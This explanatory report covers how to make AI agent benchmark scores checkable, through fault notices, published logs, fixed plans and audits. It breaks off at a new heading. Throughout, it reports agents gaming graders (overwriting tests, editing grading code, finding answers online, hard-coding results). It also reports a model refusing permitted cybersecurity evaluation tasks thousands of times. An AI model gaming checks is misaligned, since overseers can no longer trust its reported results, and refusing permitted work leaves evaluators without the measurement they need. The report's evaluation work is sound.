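# Making AI agent benchmark results checkable: disclosed faults, published trials, choices fixed in advance and the limits of self-audit

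## What an agent benchmark result consists of and how it can mislead

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks that an AI system carries out by taking actions in a software environment, with a rule for scoring the result. In SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used, the agent receives a description of a fault in an open-source Python project and edits the code to fix it. The repair counts as successful if it passes the project's tests. In other benchmarks, the agent works at a command line, uses copies of websites, or serves a simulated airline customer. The result is usually the percentage of tasks completed, and people rely on it to decide which systems to release, fund or deploy. Outsiders have long had trouble confirming these results. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2024) found that many reported accuracies were higher than the best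 of five reruns, and that the developers of two agents had marked some failed tasks as completed and left others out.

### An invented result, taken apart

Suppose a team announces that its agent scored 50% on a benchmark of 100 tasks. The agent consists of a language model, which by itself only produces text, and a scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and control loop around the model. The scaffold gives the model the task, then runs the commands the model writes and returns their output to it, in a loop. A trial is one attempt by one agent at one task. The harness is the software that runs the trials, records them and passes the results to the grader. The grader decides whether each trial succeeded, and can be a test, a script, another model or a person.

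The team also set a budget. Each trial may last an hour and use a million tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. When either allowance runs out, the harness stops the trial and the grader judges whatever the agent has left behind. The team ran one trial per task, and the grader passed 50 and failed 50. The full record of a trial, from the instructions through the model's output, the tool calls and the environment's responses to the final submission and its grading, is the log. (Usage varies. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI developer, has "transcript" for the log and "agent harness" for the scaffold.)

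A pass or fail is informative about an agent's ability only if the benchmark has both task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the designers want to test. A task lacks task validity if it asks for a script without naming a file path but the test looks in one particular place, because an able agent may fail. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent did the task. A grader that expects 96.124991 and rejects 96.12 lacks outcome validity. Cheating, also called reward hacking, is passing by a route the designers did not mean to allow, such as copying a repair from a project's later history. Contamination occurs when tasks or answers leak to the model, through its training data or during the test.

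The 50% is a result for the whole assembly, not for the model alone. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran the coding model Devstral-2 on SWE-bench Verified ten times in each of two scaffolds. It solved 63.5% of the tasks on average in a minimal scaffold of their own and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, which has more features. DeepSWE-preview, which its developers had trained inside R2E-Gym, scored 34.4% there and 31.4% in the minimal scaffold. The two models therefore look about equal in R2E-Gym, but Devstral-2 leads by some 32 points in the minimal scaffold. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, argue that running several models in one fixed scaffold supports a claim about the models under that scaffold, while letting each developer tune a complete agent supports a claim about agents. Both comparisons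 are legitimate, but a ranking that mixes them supports neither claim.

### How much of the number is chance

If an agent passes a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the invented result, that is √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from about 40% to 60%. The formula assumes that the 100 tasks are an independent random draw from a large pool of similar ones, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes explicit. The true standard error is larger when tasks come in related groups. Miller found it was three times the formula's figure on one reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage.

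If a rival scores 56% on the same benchmark and the two scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 8 points in the invented team's favour to 20 in the rival's. Because both agents faced the same tasks, an analyst with the results for each task can estimate the difference more precisely by pairing them. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.5, the interval narrows to between 4 points in the team's favour and 16 in the rival's, which still includes zero. Inconclusive gaps like this are common at the top of real leaderboards. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) examined all 45 pairs among the ten highest entries for SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. Ranking one entry above another required a lead of at least 2 points and an interval that excluded zero, and 39 of the pairs did not meet that standard.

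The standard error reflects chance in both which tasks were included in the benchmark and how the agent did on each of them in a particular run. Repeating the run reduces only the second source of error. In Miller's worked case, where the agent's chances of success on the tasks are spread evenly from zero to 100%, endless repetition would cut the variance by two thirds, which would reduce the invented team's standard error from 5 points to 2.9. To get below that, the team needs more tasks. A reader who cares only about these particular 100 tasks can ignore the error from task selection, so the simple formula gives too wide an interval, according to *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST. The variation between runs is not small, though. Across ten identical runs, the scores of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents varied by between 2.2 and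 6.0 points from worst run to best, and randomness remained even when the model's sampling temperature was set to zero, which in theory removes it.

### One try, any try, every try

Let p now be the chance that an agent completes a given task on one try. In k independent tries, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and its chance of succeeding every time is pᵏ. Averaged over all the tasks, the first is called pass@k and the second pass^k. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k because a company's customers need an agent that works every time.

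The invented 50% score is compatible with very different success rates on at least one of five tries and on all five. One agent might always complete 50 of the tasks and never complete the other 50. It would score 50% on one try, on at least one of five and on all five. Another might have an even chance at every task, and would score about 50% on one try, 97% on at least one of five and 3% on all five. Running each task only once would not distinguish the two agents.

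Running more trials of a task makes it possible to estimate pass@k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) restates the standard estimate, which is the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain at least one success. With 3 successes in 10 trials, 24 of the 45 possible pairs contain at least one success and 3 contain two, so the task counts 53% towards "any of two" and 7% towards "all of two".

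*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, giving each 20 tries at each of 507 business tasks such as refunds and insurance claims. Claude Opus 5 completed 66.5% of the tasks on one try and 47.5% on all 20. Qwen3.8-27B completed 51.7% on one try, 89.4% at least once and 10.9% every time. A developer could truthfully report any of the three Qwen figures, but the 89.4% helps only someone who can tell which of the 20 attempts worked.

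### The choices behind the number

A formula can estimate only the uncertainty that comes from chance. The rest comes from decisions, and the hypothetical team had to make at least eight.

| Choice | Options the team could defend | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | the May release; the July release | 2 |
| Scaffold | the benchmark's own; the developer's product; a home-made one | 3 |
| Budget | one hour; three hours; no limit | 3 |
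| Retries | none; a fresh start when the agent gives up | 2 |
| Broken trials | count as failures; leave out; run again | 3 |
| Grader version | as first released; with later corrections | 2 |
| Headline metric | one try; any of five; all five | 3 |
| Comparison models | rivals' published scores; rivals rerun in the same scaffold; the team's previous model | 3 |

The first seven rows allow 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 648 ways to produce a headline number, and the three choices of comparison bring the total to 1,944 ways to present one. The reader sees only one of these, although few teams would try more than a handful and many of the combinations would give similar results.

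Several of these choices have measured effects. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that some providers replace the model behind an unchanged name without notice. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a test of the budget, in which one model ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six settings of the machine's memory and processor limits. The score rose by 6 points from the strictest setting to the loosest. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra room mainly prevented crashes. Beyond that, it changed the test itself by letting the agent succeed with methods that needed more resources than the tighter limits allowed.

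Before loosening the limits, the same engineers had seen as many as 6% of tasks fail because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The exclusion rule determines which trials or tasks a score leaves out, including failures like these. Suppose six of the invented team's 50 failures were crashes of its own machines. Counting them as failures gives 50%; leaving them out gives 50 of 94, or 53%; running them again gives 53% if half succeed. Each policy is defensible, but the score can mislead if the team picks a policy after seeing the result it gives.

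Corrections to the benchmark can move scores further. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. In their repaired version, 2.1, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking hardly changed. Terminal-Bench has since reached version 4.0, with new time and memory limits, more repairs and the easiest tasks removed, so a Terminal-Bench score means little without the version number. Changing the grader can also change which agent ranks first. Huang reports that on AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent trials, human experts' labels put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while a GPT-4o-mini judge put GPT-4o first.

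Comparisons with rivals' published scores can mislead because those scores usually come from other scaffolds. Kapoor and colleagues found that only two of the nine benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had earlier results for four or more of their chosen models in the same scaffold.

Post-hoc selection means choosing which runs, tasks, settings, metrics or comparisons to report after seeing the results. The selection is hidden when the team does not publish the number and scores of the variants it did not select. The best of several noisy runs tends to overstate the agent's performance, and the standard error reported with it does not account for the selection. Selection need not be dishonest. A team that fixes its scaffold after a poor run, tries again and stops when the score looks right may believe that it has only been debugging.

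### Four separate doubts

A sceptical reader of the hypothetical 50% score may first wonder whether the run happened as reported. The logs of all 100 trials, with the exact versions and limits used, are evidence that it did, and they let an outsider recount the passes and repeat some of the trials.

Recounting the passes cannot show whether the agent did the tasks, because the grader's verdicts may be wrong. Somebody has to read what the agent did, inspect the state in which it left the environment, or grade the work again by other means. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, stress that a pass or fail alone reveals little about this, because an agent that repaired a bug may have understood the code or found the finished patch.

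A published result may be one of several the team obtained, and even flawless logs of the published run can't show whether it was, because they don't include the unpublished runs. To find out, the reader needs a dated plan or a complete account of what the team tried. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluators, advises testers who refine their set-up to record every iteration, including what they changed, why, and how the results changed. The document leaves agent tests mainly to other guides but says that many of its practices also apply to them.

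Last, the team may already have known that something was wrong. An outsider with enough time might rediscover a fault from the logs, but only the team can state what it knew when it published. Kapoor and colleagues disclosed such a fault in their leaderboard. After paying for the runs, they learned that one scaffold had leaked data to the agent, so they excluded its results and explained why. This was selection after the fact, but it was the right decision, and readers can judge it because the paper discloses it.

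Settling three of these doubts can leave the fourth unresolved. The hypothetical team might have planned a single run in advance, published every log and known of no fault, but its grader might still accept an empty file.

Five proposals address different parts of the problem. The easiest is for the team to state the faults it knows of beside the score. The team can also release the log of every trial, including the failed and broken ones, so that outsiders can recount and regrade. Pre-registration means publishing a dated plan for a test and its analysis before the results exist, so that the choices are fixed before anyone knows which of them will help. Where there is no such record, a statistical correction can lower the score or widen its interval to allow for selection that outsiders can't see. Finally, outside auditors or automated tools can replace the self-audit, in which the team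 that built or ran the benchmark checks its own work.

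## The case for stating known faults beside the score

A team that knows of a fault in its benchmark can describe it next to the score with little effort. One reason to do so is that nobody can build a perfect grader for open-ended work. A coding task has many correct solutions and far more incorrect ones, and a few tests have to tell them apart. Loose tests accept some bad patches (the code changes that agents submit), but stricter tests can reject good ones. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that adding tests that only the original human patch can pass makes a task harder or even impossible.

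If every benchmark has faults, rejecting faulty ones would leave no scores at all. But a fault does much less harm once readers know its size and direction. Someone who knows their kitchen scales read 20 grams heavy can still use them to weigh flour, but a warning that the scales are "sometimes inaccurate" is little help. For a benchmark, readers need to know which tasks have the fault, whether it raises or lowers the score, and by how much.

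Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) give such figures in *OWE-Bench*, a benchmark of 26 long engineering tasks. They ran 14 models eight times on each task and audited all 2,912 trials. They set a trial's score to zero when the model had intentionally cheated and the exploit had reached the graded work. This changed eight scores but no model's rank. Reporting only that some models had cheated would have made the problem sound much worse.

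### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a detailed guide to preventing faults and reporting those that remain. The team collected 78 benchmarks, made up of those that eight large AI developers had cited when releasing models between January 2024 and March 2025, plus award winners from academic venues. Of these, 25 were agentic, and the team studied 17 of them. The checklist combines good practice from those benchmarks, faults that other researchers had reported, advice from fields such as software testing, and the team's own experience of building benchmarks. It has 43 items in three parts.

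Ten items concern task validity. Developers should state the versions of the tools, clear away anything left over from the previous task, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, and keep the environment unchanged after release. They should also supply a program that solves the tasks, to help show that the set-up works, and look into odd results from trial runs. For example, easy tasks that agents keep failing may be impossible, and there may be a shortcut if agents succeed only on the hard tasks.

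Another 20 items concern outcome validity, and which ones apply depends on how the benchmark grades. If the grader searches the agent's reply for the right answer, it should not accept a reply that lists every possible answer. If a language model does the grading, developers should provide evidence of its accuracy and its agreement with people. If tests check code, developers should verify those tests and measure their quality, for example by how much of the code they run. If the grader compares the final state of a database or website with an expected state, the expected state should allow for every correct outcome and be too complex to reach by a trivial change.

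The last 13 items concern reporting. Six of these cover public access to the tasks and harness, protection against contamination, plans for updates, and a clear statement of what the benchmark measures. The other seven help readers to interpret a score despite faults that the developers could not remove:

- the steps taken to prevent, find and correct flaws
- a discussion of how the remaining flaws could affect results
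- a measurement of that effect
- statistical uncertainty, such as confidence intervals
- guidance on interpreting the results in light of the flaws
- the score of a human expert or another non-AI baseline
- the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing

Zhu and colleagues wrote an example report for BIRD, a benchmark in which agents turn questions into database queries. A check of 500 tasks had found that 11.65% of the reference queries were wrong. In the report, they assume that every verdict, pass or fail, has that same chance e of being wrong. If an agent's reported score is p₀, its estimated true success rate is then e + (1 − 2e)p₀. The leading agent's score falls from 74.9% to 69.1%, with a 95% interval from 66.8% to 71.4%, and its true rank could be anywhere from first to thirteenth. They therefore advise readers not to choose a model on its success rate alone.

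However, the direction of this correction depends on the assumption behind it. If wrong reference queries failed every correct answer and never passed an incorrect one, the reported score would be 1 − e times the true one, and the leading agent's true success rate would be 84.8%. The same error rate could mean that the score is six points too high or ten points too low. To find out which, a team has to examine how the grader treated actual answers to the faulty tasks.

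### What the audit of ten benchmarks found

Zhu and colleagues then applied the checklist to ten open-source benchmarks and ran experiments to measure some of the faults.

| Benchmark | Fault | Possible error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes some tasks | up to 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming | An agent can overwrite the tests | up to 100 points too high |
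| KernelBench, code for graphics processors | Randomly generated inputs miss some errors | about 31 points too high |
| WebArena, copies of websites | Text matching and a model judge accept wrong answers | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites have changed since the developers wrote the checks | 28 points too low |

The τ-bench and SWE-Lancer figures show what an agent could gain from the fault, not what any published agent gained. In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks ask for something the airline's rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, but an agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged and passes. This do-nothing agent scored 38%, ahead of an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o model at 35%. An agent that refuses because of the rules deserves to pass, so the fault inflates a score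 by at most 38 points. Running a trivial agent, as the last reporting item recommends, would have exposed the problem at almost no cost. Only one of the ten benchmarks, GAIA, had published such a baseline.

The audit's paper and blog post give different totals. Zhu, Jin and colleagues report in the paper that seven benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity and all ten had limitations in reporting. Their blog post, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, repeats both validity counts but adds that eight benchmarks had severe issues and eight failed to disclose known issues. A score table on their website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, explains most of the difference. The paper's counts match the number of benchmarks with less than full marks in the table, so a single missed item was enough for a benchmark to be counted. Nine benchmarks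 lost marks on validity, five of them on both kinds and four on one. Only Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, lost none. The post does not list its eight severe cases, but MLE-bench is the most likely of the nine to have been left out, because its only validity fault was that its prompt did not state the versions of important tools.

The eight failures of disclosure match a single reporting item, guidance on interpreting results in light of flaws, because it is the only item that exactly eight benchmarks missed. Missing this item is a narrower failing than not disclosing known faults. Four of the eight discussed the possible effects of their flaws, although only KernelBench tried to measure them.

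The post also mentions ranking changes found in earlier work. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench and corrected the program that reads the test results. On SWE-bench Verified, this exposed 169 patches that the original grading had wrongly passed and changed 11 of the 45 leaderboard rankings, or 24.4%. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original benchmark, it changed 18 of 44, or 40.9%. (An appendix to the checklist paper swaps the two percentages.) The top scores changed only slightly, but even a small correction can reorder entries that are close together. The leader on Verified fell from 55% to 53.6%, which put it level with an agent that had been 0.8 points behind.

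Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real weaknesses in web applications. One type of attack makes a database pause, so that the attacker can infer its contents from the delay. The grader looked only for the pause command in the database's log, so an agent could pass without causing a delay. This fault inflated performance by 32.5 points. Another grader rewarded agents for making the application contact a forbidden server, but agents could contact that server themselves. Preventing this lowered success rates by 10 points.

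### SWE-bench Verified from release to withdrawal

In August 2024, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of the SWE-bench benchmark. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that many of the original tasks were difficult or impossible for reasons unrelated to ability. For example, one test required a warning message whose exact wording the agent could not have known. To remove such tasks, 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, with three people labelling each. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three reported a serious problem, which eliminated 68.3% of those reviewed, and chose 500 of the rest. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one.

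OpenAI published all the reviewers' annotations and warned that the tasks had probably appeared in models' training data. This was good disclosure by the checklist's standards, but Zhu and colleagues gave SWE-bench Verified no credit for steps to prevent, find and correct flaws. That mark is hard to reconcile with a review designed to do exactly that.

An early estimate of the remaining faults was reassuring. In June 2025, Brand and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved. They judged 14 invalid and estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was flawed.

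OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct patch did not need, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the task description. A further 5.1% had other problems.

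These percentages apply only to the tasks that had given o3 trouble. They amount to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. This is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks, but it is still well above Brand and Denain's range. If no agent could fairly pass those 82 tasks, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, and the best models were already within three points of it. The faulty tasks had mattered little when the leading model scored 33%, but they now accounted for much of the gap between the best score and 100%. Because the audit concentrated on tasks a model had failed, it was also better suited to finding tests that were too strict than tests that were too lenient, the kind of error behind the wrongly accepted patches in *UTBoost*.

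OpenAI also tested for contamination by having GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. Each model could reproduce the original patch or details of the description for some tasks. This is stronger evidence of memorisation than unusually good performance. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) points out that models may do better on SWE-bench Verified than on other benchmarks partly because reviewers selected its tasks for clear descriptions. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training, so it stopped reporting them and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

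OpenAI retracted that recommendation five months later, after auditing the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro and estimating that about 30% were broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

Warnings about SWE-bench Verified have not always accompanied its scores. In June 2026, SWE-bench's own page still described the benchmark as suitable "for reliable evaluation". By contrast, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page has the label "Flawed". Epoch AI excludes 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its machines, and estimates that this changed one model's score by 0.1 points and could not change any model's score by more than 3.2 points. The page also has a dated log of changes. However, it still gives the old error rate estimate of 5% to 10%, so even a careful notice can go out of date.

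### An audit trail for every leaderboard

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, an essay accepted by the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would accompany the score and cover how people had reviewed the benchmark, what they had removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, what the developers had done to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If one part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the trail would include a separate score for that part.

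The checklist is mainly guidance for developers on building and documenting a benchmark. Ganhotra is more concerned with people who will never read the documentation, such as an engineering director who sees a score of 70% in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. The rule would also cover private benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark but, according to Ganhotra, disclosed nothing about the benchmark's contents or how they were checked. An audit trail would be an improvement, although outsiders could not verify it without access to the tasks.

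Ganhotra also complains that OpenAI published the findings of its two 2026 audits without the labels for individual tasks. With those labels, anyone with an agent's result on each task could recalculate its score without the faulty tasks. The 2024 annotations had made this kind of analysis possible. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) similarly recommends publishing scores that account for flagged tasks alongside the raw scores.

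If a detailed public label reveals a function name that a test requires but the task doesn't mention, a model trained on that label can pass the test without being any better at programming. A team can reduce this risk by publishing only the task's number and the type of fault, but outsiders then have less to check.

### A model fault notice

The invented benchmark of 100 tasks, on which a team's agent scored 50%, can show what a short notice might contain. Suppose two engineers who had not written the tasks read all 100 of them and the logs of 30 trials, and found three faults, each affecting different tasks. Scores marked "without" exclude the affected tasks from both the passes and the total.

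| Fault | Tasks affected | Direction of error | Score with them | Score without them | Date found | Version fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes an agent that does nothing | 4 | too high | 50.0% | 47.9% | 3 March | 1.1 |
| Test expects a file name that the instructions omit | 6 | too low | 50.0% | 52.1% | 3 March | 1.1 |
| Solutions were online before the model's training ended | 5 | too high | 50.0% | 48.4% | 20 April | none; new tasks planned for 2.0 |
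| All three | 15 | mixed | 50.0% | 48.2% | | |

A list of the affected task numbers should accompany the table. The agent passed all four tasks with the first fault, one of the six with the second and four of the five with the third. It passed 41 of the other 85 tasks. Removing the 15 affected tasks lowers the score by less than two points, because the faults' effects partly cancel out, and raises the standard error from 5.0 to 5.4 points, because fewer tasks remain.

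The same faults may affect a rival differently. Suppose the rival that scored 56% had passed 14 of the 15 faulty tasks, perhaps because its scaffold happened to use the expected file names. It would have passed 42 of the remaining 85, or 49.4%, and its lead would shrink from six points to about one. The notice should therefore give both scores for every agent in the comparison.

The dates show whether the team found a fault before or after it saw the results. If the team excludes tasks after seeing the results, publishing the scores with and without those tasks removes most of what it could gain by picking the better score.

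### Whether disclosure excuses a team from making repairs

A team might treat disclosing a benchmark's faults as a substitute for fixing them. KernelBench received credit for describing its flaws, discussing their effects and trying to measure them, although Zhu and colleagues thought these efforts insufficient. It still scored zero on outcome validity. Ganhotra observes that OpenAI and Anthropic have added footnotes about memorisation to some of their coding scores while continuing to report them. If the CVE-Bench team had only disclosed its faulty database check, every later user would have had to allow for a 32.5-point error that the team was able to remove.

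But repairs cannot do everything that a notice can. They do not correct scores that people have already quoted, and because they change the test, new results are not directly comparable with old ones. A benchmark team also cannot undo a model's training on solutions to the benchmark's tasks. A repaired benchmark can still have faults, too. SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to repair SWE-bench, and at least 16.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified turned out to be seriously flawed.

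Zhu and colleagues intended disclosure for limitations that developers cannot avoid, so for each fault, a team should either name the version that fixes it or explain why no fix is possible. If a fault stays open through several versions without an explanation, the notice lets readers see that the team has neglected it. The cases above are too few to show whether notices speed up or delay repairs, but they give no reason to keep a known fault secret.

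A more serious weakness is that disclosure can penalise careful teams. A team that searches thoroughly will probably list more faults than one that barely looks, so its benchmark may seem worse. The model notice therefore includes who searched and how much they read. That information still comes from a team with an interest in finding few faults, and outsiders can check it only if they have the tasks and the logs.

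## The case for releasing every trial

Outsiders need the logs to interpret scores as well as to check a notice of known faults. Kirgis and colleagues argue that an agent's score is not credible until somebody has analysed the logs behind it. People use scores to judge what an agent can do, whether it would be useful in real work and whether it would be safe to deploy. A list of passes and failures does not give enough information for any of these judgements.

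This alone is a reason to read logs, which a team could do in private. The reason to publish them is that a team has little incentive to look for faults that raise its own score and cannot anticipate every question readers will have. Kirgis and colleagues want logs to be released by default for new models and benchmarks, with access restricted where necessary.

### What a pass or fail leaves out

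Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of public logs, grouped the problems they found and checked the groups against reports by organisations that test AI systems. They distinguish threats to internal validity, to external validity and to the evaluation of safety.

A score has internal validity if it reflects the agent's ability, so failures of task validity and outcome validity both belong in this category. They can make a score too high or too low. Agents have found the answers to cybersecurity challenges in online write-ups and have edited the code that grades their work. But researchers at Transluce, which makes software for analysing logs, improved an agent's results on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. A scoring bug in HCAST, a benchmark that the evaluation group METR uses, made Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance look 16% lower than it was.

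External validity is about whether ability in the benchmark carries over to real work. METR found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the tests, often because the code was hard to read or broke the project's conventions. The same fact can threaten either kind of validity, depending on what the team claims. If a benchmark is supposed to measure an agent's general ability to carry out cyberattacks, a small token budget makes the score misleading. If the team claims only to measure the agent under that budget, the score is accurate but a poor guide to what an attacker with more money could do.

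Safety needs separate attention because a capable agent can still do damage. An agent that makes a small syntax error and one that deletes a branch of the code can both score zero, although only the second has caused a serious problem.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a threat to the internal validity of its own results. It had given nine models ten attempts at each of 71 private cybersecurity tasks, producing 6,390 logs. About 30% of one model's logs were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in those logs were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model usually submitted its refusals as answers, using the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. These attempts could not be distinguished in the pass rate from failures by a model that lacked the skill. The institute concluded that it could not tell whether the model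 could solve the tasks it had not tried.

Kirgis and colleagues chose their examples because something had gone wrong, so the collection shows that these problems occur but not how common they are.

### Four principles for analysing logs

Kirgis and colleagues recommend that analysts measuring how common a problem is first decide which kind of threat to investigate, because this determines how much evidence they need. Someone checking whether a coding agent ever deletes databases needs only a few confirmed cases and should worry mainly about missing one. Claiming that a behaviour makes success more likely requires limiting both missed cases and false alarms.

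Their second principle is to confirm that the logs contain everything needed to answer the question. For example, nobody can decide whether an agent cheated without seeing the full instructions it received.

The third is to write a rubric and test it against human judgement. The analyst starts with a broad question, reads some logs, and gradually turns the question into precise conditions. A language model can then apply the rubric to thousands of logs, but people should check a sample of its labels, preferably on logs that weren't used to write the rubric.

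Finally, the analyst should compare the labels with the outcomes. If nearly all cheating attempts occurred in trials that failed anyway, cheating did little to raise the score. A risk ratio divides the success rate of trials with a behaviour by that of trials without it. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's logs for AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, agents that checked their answers against a second source succeeded 76.7% of the time and the others 55.3%, a ratio of 1.39. This does not prove that checking helps, because better models may check more often, or easy questions may have more sources to check against. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one.

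### The airline case

The study demonstrated the method on τ-bench's airline tasks, in which an agent must serve a simulated customer without breaking the airline's policy. It tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in the same simple scaffold and measured pass^5, the chance of succeeding on all five tries.

To develop their rubric, the researchers looked for tasks with success rates below 5% and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively badly. They then used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to apply the rubric to logs of failed trials. A failure counted as the benchmark's fault only if the agent had obeyed the policy, had reasonably followed the customer's instructions, and had failed because of a flaw in the task. The researchers reviewed the tasks by hand and judged 25 of the 50 faulty. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy. Eight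 had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors, such as a date of birth in the answer key that did not match the database. Removing these 25 tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

If both averages are right, the models averaged only 1.6% on the 25 faulty tasks. Removing half of a benchmark's tasks nearly doubles the score if agents almost never pass the removed tasks, whether those tasks are broken or just hard. The result therefore depends on whether the 25 tasks are really faulty. A separate review by researchers at Amazon supports most of the diagnoses. It found 24 faulty tasks, including 20 of the 25, and the two reviews agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, when chance would produce agreement on about 25. The language models were less selective. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 12 that the human reviewers considered sound, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged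 33, including nine that they considered sound.

Kirgis and colleagues examined only failures, so they could find tasks that were unfairly hard but not tasks that were too easy. The do-nothing agent in the checklist audit passed 38% of the airline tasks, and some of those may be among the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues kept. The 40.0% is best understood as a score on a cleaner subset, and it could still be too high. Readers can check the diagnoses because the team published its verdict on each task and the transcripts behind them.

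The researchers also used the logs to check how well the agents resisted pressure. In 13 of the 25 remaining tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in, although their pass^5 scores were similar. An airline choosing between them on the published score could not have known this.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

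The Holistic Agent Leaderboard shows that releasing every log is practical on a larger scale. Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 trials of nine models on nine benchmarks of programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service, and published all the logs. The trials cost about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each. The leaderboard's harness automatically records every call to a model and labels it with the run and task, so developers can add an agent without writing their own logging code.

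A language model searched 2,184 of the logs, about a tenth of them, for behaviour described in rubrics. On AssistantBench, it found eight cases in which agents had located the benchmark's answers online. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet opened the benchmark's page after the dataset appeared in a web search (Kirgis 2025, *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs*). In another log, DeepSeek V3 had to reproduce a paper's results but could not process one of the files, so it submitted a hard-coded value. Agents also tried to book flights with the wrong credit card.

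Other problems came from the set-up. Under AssistantBench's instructions, agents should return a blank answer if they cannot find the information, but under the scaffold's instructions they had to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models therefore explained why they were not answering, and the grader marked the explanation wrong. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published research, obstacles such as missing files or software occurred in 40% of failed trials and 11% of successful ones.

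People who checked samples of the flagged logs from three benchmarks agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags. They did not check how many cases the model had missed, because that would have meant reading long logs in full, so the true number of shortcuts may be higher.

The logs also revealed the data leak that led Kapoor and colleagues to exclude one scaffold. τ-bench's official code included an agent that learned from worked examples, some of which came from the test itself. The team had already spent about $1,000 on the affected runs. Anyone else using the official code could have made the same mistake, and the scores alone would not have revealed it.

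Most of the leaderboard's results come from a single run because repeating the expensive benchmarks would have cost too much. Outsiders can use the published logs to regrade those trials, but can learn little about how much the scores would vary from run to run.

### Results for every question

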